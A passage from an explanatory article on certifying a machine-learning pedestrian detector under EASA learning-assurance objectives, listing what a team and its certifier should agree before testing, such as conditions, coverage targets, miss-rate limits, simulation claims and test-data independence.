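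| Safety Critical Systems Club objectives | Guidance | Published | Requirements and typical learning errors | Coverage that the developer can justify |

### What to agree before testing starts

EASA's pairs criterion is the only one in the table that a team could turn into a count, and even then the team must decide how to divide the conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. An applicant has to propose its own, and if the certifier rejects them after a year of testing, much of the work may be wasted. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid such late surprises.

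For the invented detector, the team should try to settle these points and write down the answers:

- **The governing document.** The two sides should name the exact issue, and decide what happens if a new one appears during the project.
- **The conditions.** The certifier should see the list of light, weather and pedestrian types, the boundaries between classes, and every combination that the team wants to exclude as impossible. An exclusion that the team adds after a failed test will rightly look suspicious.
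- **Coverage.** The team might propose the targets it set for its 24 coverage tests. If the certifier wants more combinations, they are much cheaper to arrange before the team books the track.
- **The miss rate.** They need to agree on the limit, the confidence level, what counts as an encounter, and whose figures determine how often each situation occurs.
- **Artificial inputs.** The certifier should say which claims simulation can support and how many matching track runs it wants to see.
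- **Independence.** Someone has to hold the final test data, and both sides should know how many versions the team may submit before it needs a new set.
- **Invalid tests.** A person outside the development team should decide whether a failed test was faulty, and the certifier should be able to see the original result.
- **Access.** If a supplier built the detector, the certifier may want training records or internal activations that the carmaker has no right to obtain.
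- **Later changes.** The agreement should state which tests the team must repeat after retraining, replacing the camera or selling the car in another country.
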